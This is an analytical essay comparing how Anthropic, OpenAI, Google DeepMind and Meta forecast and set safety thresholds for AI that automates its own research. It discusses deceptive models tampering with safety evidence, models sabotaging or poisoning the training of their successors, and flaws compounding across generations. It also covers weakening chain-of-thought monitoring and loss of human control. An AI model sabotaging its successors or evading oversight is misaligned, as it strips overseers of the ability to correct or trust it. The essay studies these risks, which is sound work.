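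In the third future, AI systems build their successors without people. The supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient algorithms then determine how fast AI improves, and people mostly oversee a "virtual lab" that AI runs. Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this future. The models might solve problems that people couldn't, or be wise enough to stop if they failed. Or the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Anthropic also says that people might not be able to build the tools to tell which was happening.

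The essay doesn't estimate how long any of this would take, and a pace set by compute could be slow or fast. Anthropic also says that full automation, the most extreme future it describes, would not by itself immediately change factories, markets or societies. Anthropic is more worried about the second and third futures than the first because they would leave less time to prepare.

### Clark's odds

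Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, had estimated the odds of the third future in his newsletter a month earlier. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model would be able to train its own successor with no human involvement. Clark put the chance for 2027 at 30% and did not expect it in 2026.

He thinks a demonstration with a smaller model could come within a year or two. Frontier models would be harder because they are far more expensive and many people work extremely hard on each one.

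Clark says he reached this view reluctantly, mainly from public evidence. He says he cares more about the overall trend than any one benchmark, since all benchmarks have flaws. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

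The task in a third benchmark, PostTrainBench, is closer to building a successor. An AI agent receives a small model that has only been pretrained and has to raise the model's scores by training it further. In April 2026 the best agents reached 25% to 28%, while the versions made by AI companies' own researchers reached 51%. Those versions are a demanding standard because skilled teams had prepared them for release.

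Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but that nobody yet knows how much of AI research it can automate. That is why he doesn't go above 30% for 2027. He thinks some progress depends on creative, unorthodox ideas, and he had seen little sign of these from AI. In one project, mathematicians used a Google Gemini model on about 700 open problems associated with Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. People also still cite AlphaGo's surprising "Move 37" ten years later because nothing more impressive has replaced it, which Clark counts as weak evidence against AI creativity.

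The famous open problem that Dwarkesh Patel cites is stronger evidence of creativity than anything on this list. But Clark had already warned that mathematics and computer science might be unusually well suited to AI, so success there would not show that AI is creative in general. He also thinks fairly uncreative systems could still improve themselves, only more slowly.

Clark writes that if nobody has automated AI research by the end of 2028, this will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency" in the current approach. He usefully says what would count against his view, but he infers too much from a missed deadline. He gives that outcome a 40% chance himself, and it could happen simply because progress took a year or two longer than he expected.

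His odds are for full automation and don't cover how fast AI would progress afterwards. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, he says that, contrary to some popular opinion, "AI progress is going to speed up in coming ...", but he doesn't say by how much.

One of Clark's illustrations makes most sense if the self-improvement loop is very fast. Suppose an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate and its errors carry over to the next model. Accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and roughly 60% after 500. If each generation took three months, 50 generations would take more than twelve years and 500 would take 125. The problem becomes urgent only if generations get much shorter than today's training runs, or if each one introduces far more error. Clark doesn't predict either, and offers the calculation only to show how small errors build up.

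### Amodei on how fast things could change

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote at length about how quickly AI would change the world before he did so about how quickly it would improve itself. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he rejected the idea that AI would transform the world within seconds or days of surpassing people. He argued that experiments on cells and animals take time, the necessary data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, and laws and habits slow much else. He still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace.

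Most of these limits matter less to AI research, so the essay shows that Amodei expected the rest of the world to change over years, but it doesn't show how fast he thought AI could improve inside a data centre.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that AI might be only one or two years from building the next generation by itself. This is a little earlier than Clark's odds imply, since they pass 50% only in 2028. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei was arguing for a slower pace.

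He has clearly become more worried about speed, but the later essays don't contradict the first one, because AI could automate AI research in 2027 while drug trials still took years.

### The AI-research threshold

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has a threshold for AI that does AI research or greatly speeds it up. In the current version, 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" but concedes that this is hard to define in practice. It has rewritten the definition several times.

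| Version | What reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | AI that can replicate and adapt on its own |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher", or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
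| 3.1, April 2026 | AI that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or "double the rate of progress" compared with progress without AI's help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much |

The first edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* focused more on AI that could survive and spread by itself than on AI that could do research. In the second edition, Anthropic made the ability to survive and spread a checkpoint that prompts further testing, and added a separate threshold for AI research. That threshold at first covered both automating a junior researcher's work and speeding up scaling. These are very different, because a company could automate its most junior research jobs without much effect on the overall pace of progress.

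On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public log of changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the junior-researcher test, but that confidently ruling out a pass was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the test.

Anthropic removed a threshold as its models approached it, which is fair grounds for suspicion, but it also added a separate one in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new threshold covers AI that companies rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work, for example by manipulating how they train its successors. Models can reach it well before they can double the pace of progress. Anthropic had also begun writing reports on sabotage risk before the change.

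### Twice as fast as what?

What "twice as fast" means depends on the baseline, which Anthropic has changed twice this year. In February it compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024, in wording that could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and gave an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold increase. Cotra's calculation shows that this is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's output.

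Version 3.1 compared progress with what Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. Suppose ideas were getting harder to find, so that people alone could manage only a threefold gain in effective compute each year, but AI kept the gain at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the pace, which could have counted under the April wording even though nobody would see progress speed up.

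In July Anthropic decided that it should not. Progress must now also be double the fastest pace the company saw over at least three generations of models, in a period when AI contributed little. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration", whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could" do so.

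The July version is harder to meet, but it follows from what Anthropic wants the threshold to detect. An AI that only keeps progress from slowing down is important to the company, but it doesn't mean the loop is accelerating. The threshold can also be met through automation, if AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at up to about five times the cost, whatever the effect on speed. Neither test requires a sudden jump, though the acceleration must seem likely to continue. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled puts the company close to meeting the acceleration test.

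A doubled pace is also far short of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic sets the threshold this low because automating AI research alone could, it writes, speed up AI so much that every other threat it tracks would "develop very quickly". The threshold is therefore an early warning of rapid recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic could sensibly use it even if it thought such self-improvement fairly unlikely.

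### What happens when a model reaches it

The consequences have changed more than the definition. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), an AI that could do a junior researcher's job required security strong enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic also had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. An AI that dramatically accelerated progress required, at minimum, security against theft by governments.

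Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that any developer whose model reaches the threshold make a strong case that neither insiders nor even a powerful state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model has no dangerous goals of its own. It warns that by then AI may have produced much of the evidence for this case, and that a deceptive model could have tampered with it.

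Anthropic promises to do ambitious security research, keep records of all its critical AI development work, have AI search those records for problems, and regularly test Claude's behaviour. It started the security projects in April 2026, without waiting for the threshold. It describes its detailed roadmap as a set of public goals, not "hard commitments".

Some of Anthropic's duties are firmer. If a model reaches the threshold and Anthropic removes important details from its public risk report, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic issues these reports every three to six months. If it decides that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It asks outside reviewers to respond within 30 days of receiving a report.

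This timetable suits progress two or three times as fast as before, but not an intelligence explosion. In Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold pace, the last doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about 16 days. A reviewer who took the full 30 days would be commenting on systems nearly two doublings out of date. Anthropic could publish more often in an emergency, but the written procedure depends on having time to write a report, send it out and consider the reviewer's response.

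### The change on pausing

In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped Anthropic's public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. That promise had applied regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

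In its policy, Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has reached the AI-research threshold or soon will. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures are at least as good.

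Neither promise covers the situation that Anthropic seems most worried about, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. If Anthropic can't tell how close or how careful its competitors are, it will use its judgement. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic may still pause in any circumstances. The company now says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where neither promise applies, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

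thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the basic principle of the new version. The objection is sound even if the collective-action argument is right. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would be costly. The argument itself is reasonable, though, for a company that is one of several at the frontier. It would be much less so if Anthropic were far ahead, and this is why the first of the two promises matters.

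### A lead that grows

Anthropic set out its general strategy in March 2023 in *Core Views on AI Safety*. It expected AI to have a very large impact, possibly within a decade, and treated rapid progress as a predictable result of exponential growth in training compute. This argument for fast and fairly steady improvement does not depend on AI redesigning itself. Anthropic concluded that it had to build frontier models because many dangers and safety techniques can be studied only in large models. It acknowledged that its own work could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

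The next month, TechCrunch reported on a document Anthropic had prepared for investors, in which the company said that AI models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds. This prediction assumes some kind of feedback, which could be quite ordinary, though people sometimes read it as a bet on an intelligence explosion.

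Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same steady rate. The lead stays at six months. For it to grow, the first company needs an advantage that the second doesn't get. Better models might bring in more money, for instance, which would buy chips that the second company can't afford. If this doubled the leader's pace and left its competitor's unchanged, the lead would grow steadily, without a sudden jump, from six months' progress to eighteen months' after one year and thirty after two.

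With self-improvement alone, the second company stays six months behind even when progress accelerates, provided its models speed up its research in the same way once they reach the same level. The gap in ability still grows, because more progress happens in each six months. In an intelligence explosion, a six-month delay could be the difference between a good research assistant and something far beyond human ability. A jump would make the claim to investors much stronger, but the claim doesn't depend on one.

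So far no company has become impossible to catch. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as fierce competitors in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI company. Anthropic's reason for giving up its promise to pause also depends on competitors being close behind or ahead. But the prediction was about the rounds after 2026, so it could still come true.

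Anthropic's business makes sense even without a lead that rivals can't close, or any further progress in AI. Anthropic says that in the first future, where the trend stalls, a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000 with models that already exist. If that is right, Anthropic would still have plenty to sell. Its spending plans could still be too ambitious for that future, but most fast-growing companies take that risk.

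Anthropic now promises to slow down if it gains the kind of lead it described to investors. If its models reached the AI-research threshold and it clearly had no close competitor, its policy would require it to hold back until it could show that the risk was contained. Investors who paid for a lead that competitors could not close might not welcome that.

### Whose interest the warnings serve

Anthropic published its June essay days after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing. Nolan reports that some observers wondered whether the warning was partly meant to build excitement before the share sale. Anthropic's claim that its AI may soon build its own successors also implies that the AI is very capable.

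This criticism is partly fair, since the essay's main figures are flattering and Anthropic chose them. But a company that wanted only to impress investors would have had little reason to add that its eightfold rise in code overstates the gain in productivity, or that people might lose control of its models. The concern also predates the listing. Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024, when it wrote that such abilities could bring advances faster than it could assess the risks. The timing is a good reason to rely more on outside evidence, such as METR's assessment, than on Anthropic's own account, though it doesn't show whether the forecast is right.

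Clark told Axios that Anthropic has always found it best to give people "a sense of what's coming". He wants lawmakers to understand recursive self-improvement before they start hearing about it everywhere.

An older accusation is that Anthropic uses safety to get rules that suit itself and slow down its rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused it of a "regulatory capture agenda". Anthropic rejects this. The suspicion is reasonable in principle, because a large company can usually afford the cost of new rules more easily than a small one. However, Anthropic says in its policy that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which would reduce its advantage if lawmakers followed this advice.

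Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks the company is right to give a warning but understates how dangerous self-improving AI is and how hard it would be to control. He also points out that Anthropic's essay never mentions China, a serious omission because no worldwide slowdown could work without China. His claim that self-improving AI will develop new models in seconds is much less convincing, since training runs now take months and Anthropic makes no such prediction.

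The most basic criticism is that Anthropic is building the thing it warns about. Since 2023 it has given much the same answer, that others would build it anyway and that a careful company needs its own frontier models to do useful safety research and influence the rest. This was easier to accept when Anthropic was following the leaders. A company that has doubled its own pace pushes its competitors to go faster, and each of them can give the same excuse. Anthropic has promised to delay if it gains a clear lead, which would test its sincerity, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has such a lead.

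## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta plan for

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all want AI to do more of the work of developing AI. OpenAI has gone furthest in public by setting a date for automating a researcher's job. Their safety rules, like Anthropic's, are a poor guide to their forecasts.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. The Information described the dates as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, while eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* credits them to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The dates are both a forecast and a goal, since OpenAI can improve its chances of meeting them by assigning more staff and chips to the work.

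In December 2025, OpenAI added on a new alignment blog that it was researching how to safely develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI made no claim there about how quickly such an AI would improve.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had reached the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

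The definition doesn't limit how much direction people may give. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so an intern that finishes a task lasting several days has probably had a lot of help. An AI classifier produced these figures, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Averaging over six months may also make the newest models look more dependent on people than they are.

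OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The summary of Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) describes this as agents doing three days' work for every one that people do, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of AI output a day at OpenAI's customer prices, or about $150,000 a year, assuming 250 working days.

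OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows how fast staff took up the tools, but not how much faster research went.

OpenAI also sorted what its agents wrote by the kind of work involved, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Output grew in every category between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. However, OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and choosing a project takes far fewer words than programming it, so planning would look small even if agents did a lot of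 it.

OpenAI thinks agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but doesn't say by how much. It expects the overall pace of research to rise less than its usage figures, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and compute may become a tighter limit. This is the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, and it makes OpenAI's public forecast more modest than the 3.1 figure might suggest.

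### What Pachocki expects

Pachocki published a more personal essay, *An Alien Mind*, on the same day. Pachocki (2026) writes that internal results give him a strong expectation that "this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". Taken literally, this predicts that progress will continue at its present speed. He also writes that the next few years will probably bring capability jumps "of equal or larger magnitude" compared with recent ones, with AI increasingly driving its own development. His forecast therefore allows for either a steady pace or an accelerating one. The recent jumps he refers to built up over about three years, starting with OpenAI's first convincing results on reasoning models in mid-2023, so they were not sudden in the sense of a hard take-off.

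His explanation of why AI improves gives some reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion could happen on fixed hardware. He attributes progress mainly to growing computing power, and thinks researchers discover new algorithms largely as they scale up. He calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute", and expects AI to improve the hardware as well. If he is right, progress could be very rapid, but its pace would depend partly on how quickly OpenAI could get more chips.

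Pachocki also expects progress to be limited by how far developers trust their ability to monitor their AI models, a limit that the growth models leave out. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Its evaluations show that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. But developers could ignore this limit, unlike a shortage of chips.

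Pachocki writes that OpenAI concentrates its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". OpenAI thinks it could make its models better at mathematics research, but it has chosen not to focus on that because automating AI research and alignment seems more urgent. Yet Pachocki denies that greatly accelerating research is the right choice for the field, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Anthropic defends its own position in much the same way, and its argument has the same weakness.

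Later in September, OpenAI distinguished automated research from full autonomy. Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'* quotes it as writing that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. This is compatible with OpenAI's earlier remark about "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, which used the term in its broader sense, and with its 2028 target of an AI researcher that works under human supervision. Jack Clark's odds for the same year were for research with no human involvement, which is more demanding. In practice, the difference could become small. If an AI researcher needed only occasional supervision, a company in a hurry could move to unsupervised research by checking less often.

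### When OpenAI would stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement. The first, High, applies when a model's effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI would take this as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and requires stronger security in response. The research intern sounds fairly close to this level, though an intern presumably needs more direction than a mid-career engineer.

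The second threshold, Critical, applies when a model is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI gives two indicators, either of which is enough:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is "causing a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and doing so "sustainably for several months".

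OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. In a fifth of the time, such a step would take four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's lagging indicator would be met late because it requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate by then. A model that made progress four times as fast would never meet the condition, even though it would fit four years of progress at the 2024 rate into one. In Chan and colleagues' forecast, AI progress passes five times its starting pace about 15 months after full automation and ten times about two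 months later, so the pace would be more than tenfold before the fivefold condition had lasted several months.

The leading indicator should give earlier warning, but only if OpenAI can recognise a superhuman research scientist. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls this indicator too late to be useful, because it applies only once a model does AI research better than the best humans. The critique also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or say how many months "several" means. It points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in the GPT-5.5 system card. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders make the decisions, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee.

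The critique proposes that OpenAI should halt when METR's 50% time horizon, as evaluated by an independent body, passes two months. Outsiders could check this threshold more easily, and it would not depend on comparing model generations. But a model might pass two months and still be poor at choosing research problems, or it might speed up research dramatically before then by doing millions of much shorter tasks.

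OpenAI has already applied its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which has the same rule about halting. On 7 August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach that threshold, and it restricted work on the model. *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on 1 September and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release. The rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so a Critical finding can lead to a few weeks of restrictions and then a release. Self-improvement may be harder to handle this way, because a company can block dangerous cyber requests from customers, but with AI research the main danger comes from the company's own use of the model.

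The wording of the thresholds may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety evidence it wants before each frontier reinforcement learning run, as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes. The safety posts OpenAI lists from 7 October to 9 November include no new version of the Preparedness Framework.

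By December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing a different trigger, based on capability. They want shared standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One advantage of limiting capability rather than speed is that the limit applies however quickly a company reaches it. The main measure would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step.

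### Google DeepMind's small loop

Google DeepMind has documented a loop in which an AI system already helps develop its successor. In May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini suggests changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

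One of these programs was a kernel for multiplying matrices, which Google uses in training Gemini. In their white paper on AlphaEvolve, Alexander Novikov and colleagues (2025) report that the agent made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, since making it 23% faster saves about 19% of its running time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

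Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, which in turn speeds up Gemini's training by 1%, but this feedback loop is weak. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it normally gains 1% about every three days. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each round of feedback takes months. The engineering time saved may be worth more than the 1%, because AlphaEvolve did in days what had taken people weeks or months. But it can only do this for problems that a computer can score, and people still chose the problems.

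Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop that companies were working on could close without a human. He thought this more likely in coding and mathematics, where answers are quick to check, than in sciences that need physical experiments. He also said that AI still could not come up with the right question to ask. Anthropic has a similar view of what people still do better, but Hassabis drew a more cautious conclusion from it.

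Google DeepMind's safety rules have nevertheless allowed for the most explosive outcome, though without predicting it. The first edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had two levels for AI research. A model would reach the lower level if it could greatly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the higher level if it could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour, "potentially enabling hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". Hyperbolic growth is the kind that reaches a vertical asymptote in Ord's analysis.

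In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced both definitions. The lower level required AI progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the higher one required a model that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Dropping the threefold example lets Google DeepMind act on a smaller speed-up, but leaves outsiders with no number to hold it to. A model that reaches either level needs stronger protection against theft, and Google DeepMind reviews the case for its safety before releasing it. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale use inside Google. This matters because an AI that does research could speed up recursive self-improvement without being released to customers.

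### Meta's early claim

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was among the first heads of a large company to say that AI self-improvement had begun. In a July 2025 open letter on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". He gave no measurements, so it is hard to know whether he meant more than AI helping with code or data. In July 2026, he said that AI agents had advanced more slowly than expected.

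His two remarks are consistent, since the first had already called the improvement slow. The second is useful to weigh against reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, because Meta also has plenty of chips and a strong commercial reason to talk up its agents. But the remark may reflect the quality of Meta's own models more than a limit on the technology.

Meta's strategy in the letter was to give everyone an AI that helps with their own goals, a product that could sell well whether or not AI research sped up. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covers cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons but has no threshold for automated AI research. Under the framework, rapid recursive self-improvement at Meta would require special measures only once it produced a model that was dangerous in one of those areas.

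### The thresholds compared

| Company and threshold | What the company measures | Speed-up | How long it must last | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research (July 2026) | Whether AI could replace its research staff at competitive cost, or the pace of progress against the fastest before AI contributed much | 2 times | No fixed period, but further acceleration must seem likely | Anthropic recommends a strong case that the risk is contained, and promises to delay in two situations |
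| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | How much a model helps each researcher, compared with 2024 | None stated | None stated | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Whether AI is a superhuman research scientist, or the time each model generation takes, compared with 2024 | 5 times | Several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, lower level (February 2025) | The pace of AI progress against historical rates | "Substantially" faster | None stated | Stronger security and a safety review |
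| Google DeepMind, higher level (February 2025) | Whether AI can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost | None stated | None stated | Stricter security and a safety review |
| Meta (February 2025) | No measure for AI research | None | None | Nothing specific to AI research |

The same event could therefore have different consequences at each company. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is close to Anthropic's own threshold, and Google DeepMind might well call it substantial. At OpenAI it would be far below the Critical speed-up, and at Meta it would trigger nothing. The thresholds also have little to do with how fast each company expects take-off to be. OpenAI has the highest threshold and the firmest response, and a company that intends to stop altogether has a reason to set its threshold high.

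### Whether the plans need a jump

Of the three companies, OpenAI most clearly aims to automate AI research. Google DeepMind works on parts of the self-improvement loop, though its chief executive doubts that the loop can yet be closed. Meta has said little about how it would close it. OpenAI is also the only one to report that its agents are already speeding up its research overall. None of the three has published a forecast in which full automation leads to a sudden jump, but Google DeepMind, in its first framework, and OpenAI, with its Critical threshold, both prepare for something like one.

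The companies' strategies also don't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI hopes that automated research will make advanced AI cheaper, improve alignment and strengthen defences against other AI. An automated researcher that only doubled the pace of progress would help with all three. Even in the race to stay at the frontier, companies with automated research only need to keep ahead of companies without it.

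OpenAI's plan depends much more on a jump not happening. Pachocki wants to build an automated researcher, work with it on alignment over many rounds, and find ways for people to remain part of the loop. Each round takes time because people have to study what the last system did before deciding how to train the next one. If a new generation arrived every few days, they would not have time for this, and OpenAI would have to slow the loop down or let it run without them.

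## Oversight during a fast loop, and proposals to slow it

A fast self-improvement loop is harder to oversee than a slow one, because people need time to study each new model. A team that needs two months to test a model properly has ten months to spare if the next model arrives after a year. If a new one arrives every two weeks, four more will exist by the time the team finishes testing the first, and each will have helped to build the one after it.

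### How a flaw could pass from one model to the next

The worry is that a flaw in one system's goals could reach its successors and get worse along the way. The argument has three premises:

1. AI does more and more of the work of training its successors, including writing the data and grading the answers.
2. People check less and less of that work.
3. The checks don't improve as fast as the models do.

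If all three hold, a flaw can pass into the next model through its training, and people will probably miss it. This could happen by accident if, for example, a slightly sycophantic model used as a grader gave higher marks to flattering answers, which would teach its successor to flatter more. It could also happen on purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

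The first premise is already partly true, since Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. There are signs of the second too. Anthropic's staff correct Claude less often than they did a year ago, and a version of Claude now helps review the company's code. Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research could lose the expertise they need to spot problems in it.

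The third premise matters most and is the hardest to settle. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, and that nobody has found a reliable way to use AI to oversee other AI. But a few generations are weak evidence of a trend, and better tools could reverse it.

Even together, the premises show only that a flaw could survive, not that it would grow. It grows only if training amplifies it faster than the checks remove it. Suppose training makes some bad behaviour three times as common in each generation, and the checks then remove half of it. The behaviour becomes 1.5 times as common with each generation, and about 11 times as common after six. If the checks removed 80% instead, less than 5% of the original amount would remain after six generations. These figures are invented, but they show that the outcome depends on whether the combined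 effect of training and checks multiplies the behaviour by more or less than 1 each generation, as with the neutrons in Fermi's pile. Jack Clark's example of a 99.9% accurate alignment technique leaves out the checks, so it shows how errors build up when nothing corrects them.

A faster loop makes this worse because it fits more generations into a year and leaves less time to check each one.

### Whether safety research could keep up

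The main reply is that AI could also speed up the checks. If the models doing the research are capable and well aligned, they might solve alignment problems that people have not. Anthropic's August experiment is some early evidence for this. In 60 hours, a weaker Claude model found a way to remove most of the measured misbehaviour from an early version of a stronger one.

However, that experiment used problems that already had benchmarks. Which of the two outcomes occurs would depend on whether people can recognise good safety work without trusting the model that produced it. If they can, faster AI research means more good safety work. Otherwise, a flawed model could produce a lot of convincing but mistaken work, and a deceptive one could do so deliberately.

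How well a model is aligned could affect how well it aligns its successor, so the alignment of the last model that people fully understood could have a lasting effect. Companies also have to assign enough of the new AI researchers to safety. If nearly all of them worked on capabilities, the gap between capabilities and safety could widen even if they were just as good at safety research.

### Three risks of an intelligence explosion

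Chan and colleagues list loss of oversight as one of three risks that an intelligence explosion would increase. The paper has 22 authors, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, whose companies would have to follow any rules that resulted from it.

Another risk is that capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. An intelligence explosion would bring forward dangers such as biological attacks and job losses, but perhaps not the defences against them. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and distribute vaccines and give them to one person at a time. A model that can help design a pathogen might also arrive before good safeguards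 against its misuse.

The remaining risk is that power becomes concentrated. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can restrain each other only while none can vastly outthink the rest. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and rivals that feared this might attack first. People with secret access to a frontier model could use it to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize more power.

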